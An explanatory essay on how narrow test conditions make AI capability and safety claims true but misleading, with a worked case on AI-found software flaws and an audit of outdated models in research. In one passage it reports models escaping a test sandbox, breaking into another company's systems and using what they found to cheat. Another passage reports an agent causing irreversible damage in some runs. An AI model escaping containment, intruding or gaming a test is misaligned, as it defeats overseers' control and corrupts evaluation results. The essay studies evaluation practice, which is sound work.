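# How Narrow Test Conditions Make AI Capability and Safety Claims True but Misleading

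## What a test result says and what its conditions leave unsaid

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model or system, run to support a claim about it. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes, universities and independent testing groups run their own. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens them to standardized tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies and governments partly rely on such tests when making major decisions about releasing models.

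Every evaluation has test conditions, which are everything the tester chooses: the model version and its settings, the questions, the tools, the budget, the environment, the scoring and the comparison. A statement such as "the model cannot write a working exploit" or "attacks succeeded 0% of the time" can be accurate under one set of conditions and wrong under another. Readers often never see the conditions, and they take the statement to be about the model, or about AI in general. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities in their glossary as what a person or an AI system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions", a qualification that headlines tend to omit.

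### Models, systems and elicitation

A model is a trained program that takes an input, such as text, and produces an output. Most people use a system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a chat window, a search tool or a content filter. Two systems that use the same model can behave quite differently.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) traces the reasoning that usually leads from a benchmark score to a claim about professional work. A model scores highly, someone reads the score as a sign of general reasoning, a firm expects a product built on that model to do professional work, and the firm counts on human reviewers to improve the result. Each step needs its own evidence, and even sound evidence for two steps may not connect them, because one study may test the model's unaided answers and the other a memo that a lawyer has reviewed. Reynolds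 cites vendors of legal-research tools who advertised their products as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because the products drew on retrieved documents. Researchers later tested the tools and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Testers also give models a scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and act in steps. Without a scaffold, a model looking for a flaw in a program can only write down its best guess, but with one it can run the program, read the error message and try again. All this uses tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The token budget is the number of tokens the tester allows for one attempt at a task.

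Elicitation means getting a trained model to show its best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to break a problem down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, adding scaffolds, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. According to the institute, these techniques can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test got out of a model and what a better effort would get. Testers can't tell how large this gap is from a single result, so they have to try harder to elicit better performance.

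Not every test should try to elicit a model's best performance. A bank that wants to know how a chatbot will serve its customers should test it with the kinds of prompts customers type. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is joint guidance by the testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends matching the level of elicitation to what the test measures.

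A safeguard is a measure against harmful use, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering requests before they reach it. A model report is the document that a developer publishes with a model, including its test results. Companies also call it a "system card" or "model card".

### Three kinds of claim

A capability claim states that a model can do something, such as solve graduate-level physics problems or repair faulty software. An inability claim states that it cannot. Developers usually offer inability claims as a reason why release is safe, but AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that they rarely explain why the results support the claim. A safeguard claim states that a model or its filters resist misuse or attack.

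A model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge or because its safeguards work, and people easily confuse the two. A model that declines to describe how to make a nerve agent may know the method in detail, and rewording the request may bring it out. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, therefore measures hazardous knowledge, resistance to attack and the harmfulness of answers separately. Knowledge scores alone overstate the risk because a knowledgeable model may still refuse, while refusal rates alone understate it because a model may refuse most requests but give usable help on the few it answers. The framework does not add the scores into a single number because they have different units and none determines the others.

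A capability score depends on whether the tester leaves the model's safeguards on. With safeguards on, a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the score reflects both the model's ability and its tendency to refuse. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record whether they left safeguards on, and why.

### Why a success and a failure differ in weight

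If a model completes a task in a test, it can do that task, at least under the test's conditions. If it fails, the tester has learned that this test did not bring the capability out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that such tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether their elicitation was the best possible. The model might succeed with more training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with it.

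Barnett and Thiergart's main example is from 2024. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The 5% figure was still a correct report of the original test. Barnett and Thiergart think that later models, trained to act as agents, may need less help from scaffolds, though they call this very uncertain. If they are right, gaps this large should become rarer, but a test result would still be only a lower bound on what a model can do.

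The lower bound assumes that the success was genuine, but models sometimes find the answers online or in files that a tester left accessible. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts that the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. A high score from such a run would be worthless as a measure of the models' ability to do the assigned tasks, although the break-in itself clearly demonstrated capability.

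One success also doesn't establish that a model succeeds reliably or safely. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a leading model that attempted the same task 32 times, passing 27 times and doing irreversible damage in the other five runs. An auditor who watched only one run would have had an 84% chance of missing the damage, and could then have truthfully written that the model finished the task without harm.

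Failures are weak evidence of inability for two reasons, and more trials can address only the first, which is chance. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat an inability claim as a statistical hypothesis. They ask whether the number of successes in a given number of independent trials justifies concluding that the true success rate is below a stated safety threshold. They find that several widely cited negative results rest on too few trials for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply.

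A test that finds no harmful answers can be strong evidence against a frequent harm but almost no evidence against a rare one, so it is wrong to dismiss every negative finding. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for a benchmark of 520 prompts. If a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and all 520 answers are harmless, the odds that it has the higher rate fall to about a fourteenth of what they were. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result only lowers the odds to 77% of their former value.

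The other weakness is lack of effort in testing, which repeating the test doesn't fix. Another thousand runs of the original GPT-4 Turbo test would have measured the 5% more precisely but come no closer to the 71%. Kaur makes the general point that a harm rate depends on the testing procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling, as well as the model. A tester who changes any of these conditions can change the rate without changing the model.

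The same reasoning applies to safeguards, except that a lower success rate is the better result. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate as the fraction of attacks that a human or automated judge counts as successful. Some testers instead report the fraction of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. If they try ten rewordings of each of 100 harmful requests, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, each on a different request, the rate is 3% of attacks but 30% of requests.

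Whichever unit the testers use, the result is a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, because a better attacker can repeat everything the testers did and then try something else. A low rate is reassuring only if the testers are better at finding weaknesses than the attackers they worry about, which Barnett and Thiergart consider extremely hard to achieve in practice. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the testing team had limited access or resources. The measured rate can also be too high if the judge counts harmless answers as successful attacks. And because the bound concerns determined attackers, it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users will encounter harmful output.

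### True but misleading

A claim is technically true but misleading when it holds for the conditions tested but leads an ordinary reader to infer something wider. Consumer law likewise considers the impression a statement leaves as well as its literal words. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim with an invented case in which one attack method succeeds 65% of the time in a test and another succeeds 40% of the time. The claim that the first method had the higher success rate describes those attacks on that system, and nobody can dispute it. The claim that it would also succeed more often against the wider range of requests an attacker might make is an inference, which needs a suitable sample. The claim that it is the superior method is an evaluation, which also needs an argument that this success rate is the right measure of superiority. Readers go from the first claim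 to the last without noticing the steps. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, would object even to calling a benchmark score a measurement of capability, because doing so already assumes a theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

Researchers often generalise too far from their own tests. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in AI evaluation research generalise from particular models to AI as a class. Results on the same subject can also be overgeneralised in opposite directions, as two studies of AI assistance for novices in biology show. In a study described by CSIS, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The participants only wrote protocols, so the result does not show that AI makes novices far better at producing viruses. In a separate laboratory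 trial with 153 participants, researchers found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work. That trial used models from mid-2025, which is too narrow a basis for concluding that AI in general does not help novices in the laboratory.

Depending on the kind of claim, a restriction on test conditions can make the claim look better supported than it is ("inflates" in the table below) or less well supported than it is ("deflates").

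| Restriction | "The model can do X" | "The model cannot do X" | "The safeguards hold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | Deflates: the model might succeed with tools | Inflates: the failure may vanish once the model has tools | Inflates: attackers cannot plant instructions in web pages or files that the model opens |
| Easy questions or crude attacks | Inflates: success may not extend to harder work | Deflates: passing easy items can hide a real inability on hard ones | Inflates: the developer may have trained against these very attacks |
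| Short token budget, few attempts | Deflates: the model stops before it finishes | Inflates: running out of budget looks like inability | Inflates: attackers give up before they find a way in |
| Safeguards left on | Deflates: refusals count as failures | Inflates: a refusal passes for ignorance | No distortion, if the released product has the same safeguards |

A model report normally contains claims of all three kinds, so a sceptical reader cannot discount every number in the same way. For example, a low test budget makes a high coding score more impressive but a low cyberattack score less reassuring.

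### Why testers narrow their tests

Test conditions are often narrow for good reasons, including money. Every additional question, repetition and hour of expert grading adds to the cost, and outside evaluators often have small budgets. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, and recommends them for organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

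Testers also fix conditions so that they can compare models. To rank two models, they must at least score the answers by the same rule. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it harder to decide whether prompts and settings should also be the same. Holding them constant simplifies comparison, but a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and the result then gives little idea of what the second model could do. A test that is good for ranking models may therefore be weak evidence that any of them lacks a capability.

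Testers also need control over test conditions. Cutting off the internet stops a model from looking up the answers, but it also removes a tool the model would have in real use. CSIS argues that safe tests on dangerous subjects cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and should not try to after the recent escapes. Safety is also a reason for some secrecy, since publishing every detail of a weapons-related test might give people instructions for misuse. Publishing the questions of any test would also risk their ending up in the training data of later models. CSIS proposes that developers disclose enough about methods and limitations for an audit and withhold what would enable harm.

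A mismatch between a claim and its test does not prove bad faith. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) observes that AI companies' headline claims often mislead, while their specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct. It adds that exaggeration need not be deliberate, because it is hard to know how well a model performs. Academics may test an outdated model because journals are slow or because they lack access to a newer one. If the tester has stated the conditions, a reader can judge whether a claim's wording goes beyond the test without knowing the motive behind it.

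## Writing the claim out in full: a worked example from software security

A good first step in writing or judging a claim is to restate it as one sentence with a slot for each test condition:

A full claim specifies which model was tested and with which settings, what material and tools it was given, what it did and in how many attempts, which scoring rule was used, and what the result was compared with.

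The writer fills the slots from the source and puts "not stated" where the source gives nothing. A missing detail doesn't make the claim false, but a reader must find it out before comparing the claim with another. The verb needs as much care as the conditions, because finding a flaw in a program, recognising a flaw someone else has already located, and building an attack that exploits it are separate tasks that headlines often blur.

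In April 2026 several companies published tests of AI models on the same two software flaws, under headlines that seem to contradict each other. Writing each claim out in full removes most of the contradiction.

### Anthropic's claim

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it first released only to selected partners because of its skill at computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had "fully autonomously identified and then exploited" a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. "Fully autonomously" here means that no human took part after the initial request. An exploit is code that turns a flaw into a working attack. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

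The scaffold placed the model in a sealed environment that held the program and its source code but had no internet connection. The model first rated the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then each focused on a different file, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy could read the code, run the program and test suspected bugs with debugging tools. Finally, another copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

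For FreeBSD, the full sentence reads:

> Claude Mythos Preview, with settings *not stated*, was given the source code of the FreeBSD kernel, tools to run and debug it, and a short request to find vulnerabilities and exploit them. It found the flaw and built an exploit in *an unstated number of runs*. The exploit worked, which proved the result. The model was compared with *no other model on the same search*.

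For OpenBSD, Carlini and colleagues report about a thousand runs of the scaffold, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. For FreeBSD, they mention only several hours of scanning and hundreds of files, so a reader can't tell whether the model would spot the flaw nearly every time it opened the right file, or only rarely.

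We can partly fill in the claim's comparison with other models. An outside company had already shown that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on known flaws in the Firefox browser, where Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is much better at building exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate capabilities, and calls the model a major advance in exploiting them. But these results don't show what Opus 4.6, or a much cheaper model, would have found in the same search of FreeBSD.

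### AISLE's eight out of eight

The security company AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, answered within two days. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that eight out of eight models had detected "Mythos's flagship FreeBSD exploit". The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Written out in full, his claim is:

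> Fort judged that eight small or cheap models each recognised the flaw in one call. Each model was given the one function that contains the flaw and an explanation of where its input comes from, but no tools. The models' settings were *not stated*, and there was *no comparison with code that lacked the flaw*.

A function is a named block of code that does one job. This one is 58 lines long, in a file of 1,653 lines, and the FreeBSD kernel has about 7.5 million lines. Fort had therefore done nearly all the searching before the models saw anything. "Exploit" is also the wrong word for what the models detected, which was the flaw. Fort asked follow-up questions about how an attacker might use the flaw, but no model built or ran an attack.

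The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, even with the same help. Of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b recovered the whole chain of reasoning behind the flaw, another recovered part of it, and a third called the code robust. These details were easily lost as the story spread. The headline of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes small open models as hunting the same bugs, although the article explains that Fort supplied the code snippets.

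### Semgrep's two widths

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, varied how much code the models saw. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on both flaws, showing them first the whole file and then only the function, with eight runs in each condition. The prompt was roughly "find the vulnerability in this file".

Given only the FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 identified the function and the mechanism of the flaw in all eight runs. Given the whole file, GPT-5.4 did so in two runs and missed the flaw in the other six. Opus 4.6 reported the right function in seven runs, but second, after a different bug. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 missed the flaw in all eight whole-file runs. Given only the function, it gave a complete account in one run and two of the three components in the other seven.

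These numbers depend on Semgrep's scoring rule. When a model sees a single function and a prompt that assumes there is a vulnerability, it gets little credit for naming that function, so only the mechanism it describes is informative. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro named the FreeBSD function in all eight runs but never gave the mechanism Semgrep was looking for. No model earned the top score on FreeBSD, which required stating the size of the overflow or the limit that determines it. That limit does not appear in the function. A "miss" in the whole-file test isn't necessarily a false alarm, because the model may have reported a different real bug.

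Semgrep's summary overstates its results. It says that none of the models found the two flaws "without extremely revealing hints", yet two of them explained the FreeBSD flaw every time they were given the function. The text also reports no successes on the FreeBSD function for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, while the run-by-run table shows at least two. Readers can notice these discrepancies only because Semgrep published the individual runs.

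### Did the prompts give the answer away?

Semgrep objects that AISLE told its models how this particular vulnerability worked, as well as what kind to look for. Fort published his prompts, so readers can check this.

This claim is largely right for OpenBSD, because Fort asked the models to consider how the code compares sequence numbers when those numbers wrap around, which is the central difficulty of that flaw. It goes too far for FreeBSD. Fort told the models that a length value came from a network packet and gave the maximum that other code allowed for it. These two facts point towards the flaw, but he did not tell the models that the function failed to check whether the data would fit. One reader counted only 27 lines of code in the prompt, about half of the original function, so Fort had also removed some distractions.

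Semgrep's results suggest that strong models didn't need this help, since Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded on the FreeBSD function without it. The results are less informative about the small models in Fort's test, most of which Semgrep did not include. DeepSeek R1, which was in both tests, provides weak evidence that Fort's explanation helped. It recognised the flaw every time with the explanation, but without it described the mechanism in at most three of Semgrep's eight runs, and three of the others returned empty responses.

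### Who does the narrowing?

Fort had stated most of the limits himself. He called his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, because he had given them the function directly and often added hints. He had not tested the models with tools or repeated attempts. He also wrote that he disputed only the idea that such abilities were exclusive to Mythos Preview, not that the model had them.

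Fort answers the charge that he made the task too easy by arguing that a well-designed scaffold narrows the search anyway. Anthropic's scaffold ranked the files and gave each copy of Mythos Preview one file to concentrate on, so the model did not read the kernel from end to end either. But Fort knew where the flaw was when he chose the code, whereas Anthropic's scaffold narrowed the search without that information. Supporting his argument would therefore require a test in which software chooses the piece of code.

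Vidoc Security, another security vendor, ran a test of this kind in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. The model first planned how to split a file into chunks, and a separate copy then examined each chunk, with access to the rest of the code. The FreeBSD file became 42 chunks, one of which was the flawed function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the flaw in all three runs. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

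AISLE then built a simple scanner, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. For each file, a cheap model writes a security briefing, a second call uses it to look for bugs, and further calls challenge each finding. Given the whole FreeBSD file, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. GPT-5.4 found it in all three of its runs, compared with two of eight under Semgrep's single prompt.

| What the model received | Tester and method | Result on the FreeBSD flaw |
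|---|---|---|
| Function with context | Fort: one call, no tools | 8 of 8 models |
| Function alone | Semgrep: one prompt | Opus 4.6: 8 of 8 runs; GPT-5.4: 8 of 8 |
| Whole file | Semgrep: one prompt | GPT-5.4: 2 of 8 runs; Opus 4.6: 0 of 8 as main finding, 7 of 8 as second finding |
| Whole file | Vidoc Security: model splits the file into chunks | Opus 4.6: 3 of 3 runs; GPT-5.4: 3 of 3 |
| Whole file | Fort: AISLE's scanner | GPT-5.4: 3 of 3 runs; five smaller models: 10 of 15 |
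| Whole codebase | Carlini and colleagues: Anthropic's scaffold | Mythos Preview found it; number of runs not stated |

The whole-file rows support Fort's reply, at least for this flaw. Part of the difference, though, comes from scoring. Semgrep gave full credit only for a model's main finding, while Vidoc and AISLE counted the flaw if their systems reported it at all. Under that looser rule, Opus 4.6 would have scored seven of eight in Semgrep's test, close to its result with Vidoc. GPT-5.4 would still have scored only two of eight, so the scaffold probably did matter for that model.

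In all five tests above the last row, the testers chose the file or function because they knew it contained the flaw. None of them had another model search the whole codebase for it, which is what Anthropic's claim was about. APNIC's later *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) comes closer. In it, a researcher describes reproducing Anthropic's findings and discovering new flaws with three models (Opus 4.6, a smaller Anthropic model and an open-weight Chinese one), all inside a workflow built for the purpose.

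### What a test with only buggy code hides

After Fort published his first results, a reader gave the repaired version of the FreeBSD function to GPT-OSS-20b, the smallest of the eight models, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested six of the models on the buggy and repaired versions, running each model three times per version. All 18 answers on the buggy code were correct, but 12 of the 18 on the repaired code were wrong. Only GPT-OSS-120b recognised the repaired code as safe in all three runs. Three models, including GPT-OSS-20b, called it vulnerable every time.

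Fort's original test could not have revealed this because it had no safe samples. A program that prints "vulnerable" whatever it reads would also have scored eight out of eight. The detection rate is the share of buggy samples that a model flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe samples that it flags. A test set without safe samples cannot measure the false alarm rate, however many models or runs the tester adds. For the three models that flagged both versions every time, the answer "vulnerable" was no evidence of which version they had seen.

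False alarms matter most when flaws are rare. Suppose 10 functions in a codebase of 10,000 are vulnerable, and a model flags all 10 but also flags two-thirds of the safe ones, the rate in Fort's follow-up. Only 10 of its 6,670 reports would be correct. These models' real false alarm rate is probably lower, because repaired code looks almost the same as buggy code, which makes it an unusually hard test. But nobody can work out the real rate from Fort's test or Semgrep's, because both used only buggy code.

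Fort took the result as support for his view that the system around the model has to catch such errors. His scanner did much better, wrongly reporting the repaired flaw in only one of 18 runs. GPT-OSS-20b went from three false alarms in three runs to none, though it also missed the real flaw once. However, this test counted only reports of that flaw, so a run could pass on the repaired file while raising false alarms about other parts of it.

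AISLE also ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's checks, and Fort's team closely reviewed the top 30 to 40. Some were genuine new bugs, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed at least one. So cheap models in a simple scaffold can evidently find flaws without anyone pointing to them. Fort does not say how many of the reviewed findings were wrong.

In an independent test, *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner with two small open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the famous flaw. At first, neither model's final list contained the flaw. The list from Google's Gemma 4 31B had 30 findings marked as valid, but when clearbluejar checked them against the source code, only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the famous flaw. Gemma then caught the flaw in all 17 further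 scans of the right file, so the first miss was bad luck. The false alarms were a lasting problem. An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach each reported bug cut the 30 findings to five, and it kept the famous flaw when clearbluejar supplied it separately.

Anthropic's account also doesn't state how many reports the model's final check rejected, or how many it let through that turned out to be wrong. A working exploit does rule out a false alarm in the FreeBSD case, and a standard checking tool can confirm that many memory errors are real. Carlini and colleagues also report that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports.

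### Interests and later claims

Every company in the dispute had a product to sell. Anthropic sells access to its models. AISLE, which concluded that the advantage lies in the system rather than the model, sells such a system. Semgrep recommended using conventional software to pick out suspicious code before a language model examines it, and admitted that this result was "not unwelcome". Vidoc ended its article with an argument for its own product. These commercial interests don't make the measurements wrong, but they are a reason to look closely at which conditions each company chose and which it left out.

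AISLE's later marketing also changed the first slot of its claim, from small models to the company's full system. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort argues that this system matches Mythos at discovering new flaws. The right evidence for that claim is the system's record of finding new flaws that maintainers have confirmed, which AISLE cites. The test of eight small models on one isolated function is not evidence for it.

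Semgrep returned to the subject in August with *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, which reports precision, the share of a model's reports that are correct, and recall, the share of known flaws that it finds. The test covered one type of flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. Mythos ranked in the upper half for precision but 15th of 17 for recall. Semgrep notes that Mythos was tested differently from the other models. A language model judged its answers, while a fixed matching rule scored theirs, and it was looking for many types of flaw at once. Its low recall ranking may therefore partly reflect how Semgrep ran and scored it, and concerns a different type of flaw from the two that Anthropic had publicised in April.

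## Choosing which model to test and what to compare it with

A full claim begins with the model tested and ends with what the tester compared it with. Both must be specific, because a name such as "GPT-4" covers a family of models that perform differently, and a score that is impressive beside one rival or group of people can be ordinary beside another.

### Version, tier, reasoning mode and checkpoint

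Chan notes that companies keep training their models after release and update them under the same name, sometimes without an announcement. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 beat the March 2023 original on almost every standard benchmark. Updates can also make a product worse, when a company switches to a model that is cheaper to run. If a tester writes only "we tested GPT-4" and gives no date, readers can't work out later which version was tested.

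Companies also sell most models in several sizes, or tiers. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and the less capable Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day. Many newer models have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its working before it answers, and users can often choose the effort level. The public leaderboard Arena now includes such settings in the names of its entries. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* for September 2026 lists "gpt-6-sol-max" and "claude-opus-5.5-high", which end with the effort level.

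*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers typically finish with several candidate versions of a model, each better at different tasks, and choose one to release. Test results for a rejected candidate or an earlier checkpoint (a version saved during training) may not hold for the released model. If the test was for a dangerous capability, the results may understate what the released model can do, because later training can add abilities.

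The right choice depends on the claim:

| Claim | Version and tier | Reasoning mode | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This product does X well for its users" | The one users get | The default | On |
| "This model cannot do X, so release is safe" | Final checkpoint, strongest tier | Highest effort | Off |
| "The safeguards hold" | Every tier on sale | Every mode users can select | On, exactly as released |
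| "AI cannot yet do X" | Several of the best models available on the test date | Highest effort | Off, or refusals counted separately |

A developer that makes both an inability claim and a safeguard claim has to test the model with the filters off and again with them on.

If an old or small model can do X, a stronger one from the same family very probably can too, so testing the weaker model does little to undermine a claim that AI can do X. But the weaker model's failure is no evidence about the stronger one, so it doesn't justify conclusions such as "AI cannot do X".

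### How far published research lags behind

Academic papers often test models that better ones have already overtaken. *Frontier Lag*, an audit by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, measures how far behind the tested models are. It also estimates that about half of abstracts generalise from particular models to AI as a class.

They searched OpenAlex, an index of scholarly publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT". Of the 112,303 results, they kept the 18,574 that tested a named language model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law or coding, and reported a numerical result. A DeepSeek model read the abstracts, plus the full text of the 4,766 papers where it was available, and extracted which models each paper tested and how it worded its conclusions. Two people coded a sample of papers as a check.

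Gringras and Salahshoor measured distance with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the strongest model it covered from the score of the strongest model publicly available at the time of the test. They could do this for 12,668 papers.

The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, a later model from a higher tier. About 17% of the papers had no gap at all. The gap grew by about 4 points a year because the best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year, while the models researchers tested improved at roughly two-thirds of that pace.

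The direction of this finding is solid, but its size depends heavily on an assumption about dates. Only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the test took place. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed a test date 180 days before publication. With no delay, the median gap would be 14.84 points, and with a one-year delay it would be 3.83. Among the 746 papers that dated their tests and covered a model with an index score, the median was 3.52. At 12.5 points a year, the headline gap amounts to about ten months of progress, and a gap of 3.52 points to a little over three. The 3.52 figure is the only one of these based entirely on reported dates, but it could be too low for the whole literature, because researchers who date their tests may also choose models more carefully.

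Vague model names also add uncertainty. The audit listed GPT-3.5 or an older model as the strongest in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, but most of those researchers had written only "ChatGPT", which it counted as GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead matched "ChatGPT" to the model behind it at the time, the overall median gap fell to 9.01.

They also found 4,014 papers in which researchers had tested a lower-tier model although a stronger one from the same family was available, with the two release dates no more than 90 days apart. The median gap between the two models was 12.63 points. Of these cases, 2,588 paired GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose listed release dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart, and using that date excludes these cases and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

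Readers often can't correct for all this because papers omit the settings. Of the full texts on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on, and of those on models that can use tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had any. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to close these gaps. Conclusions are also getting broader, as the odds that an abstract concludes something about "AI" as a class rose by 23% with each year of publication. Overall, 52.5% of abstracts did so, though this figure depends somewhat on judgment, since one human coder's labels alone would give 50.2% and the other's 58.6%.

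The audit's search probably found only about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas where Gringras and Salahshoor checked its coverage, though the models tested in the missed papers seemed no closer to the best ones. More importantly, they didn't rerun any tests, so nobody knows how many published conclusions a newer model would overturn. The audit found no significant difference between papers with negative and positive conclusions in how far the tested models were behind the best ones.

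### How shortfalls compound

Several small shortfalls can add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine conditions, including the model's tier, its reasoning mode, its tools and its scaffold. Suppose each condition leaves the model with 90% of the performance it would have under the best choice. If the losses are independent, they multiply:

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

The test would then bring out only 39% of what the best conditions would. If each condition left 95%, the result would be 63%.

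They also apply the idea to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix faults in real software projects. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 80.8% at its highest reasoning setting, and they estimate that nine downgrades would reduce this to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps use results measured on that benchmark, and each of those also changes the model. For example, the step for reasoning mode also replaces Opus 4.6 with the older Opus 4. The other six steps are estimated from the nearest published comparisons.

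Multiplying the losses assumes that the conditions are independent. Gringras and Salahshoor call this a simplification because conditions interact and can compensate for one another. For example, a model that reasons at length may need less help from a scaffold, so the combined loss would be smaller than multiplication predicts. They also offer a second picture, in which each condition sets a ceiling and the lowest ceiling determines the result. If this were literally true, nine ceilings at 90% would leave the model at 90%, and raising only one of them would change nothing. The 39% therefore illustrates how losses could compound and isn't suitable for correcting published scores.

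### When the tested model is not the released one

A developer can create the opposite error by testing a specially tuned variant and releasing a different one. The best-known case comes from LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena and now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena then calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom.

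Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In its announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Meta credited Llama 4 Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". The experimental version ranked second, but people could only download a different version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) quotes LMArena's response that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena announced that it would test the standard version as well.

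Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". However, readers were not told that the result did not apply to the freely available model. Meta's sentence was accurate, but many readers would have taken 1417 as the score of the model they could download.

Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard in the run-up to the release, as Singh and colleagues discovered by collecting samples of its contests. Most of them work at Cohere, whose own models compete there. They argue that private testing inflates scores even when the variants are equally good. Each score is an estimate of a variant's strength and includes some luck from the particular votes it received. If a developer tests N equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, then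 on average:

E[max(score₁, …, score_N)] > E[score of a single variant]

Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

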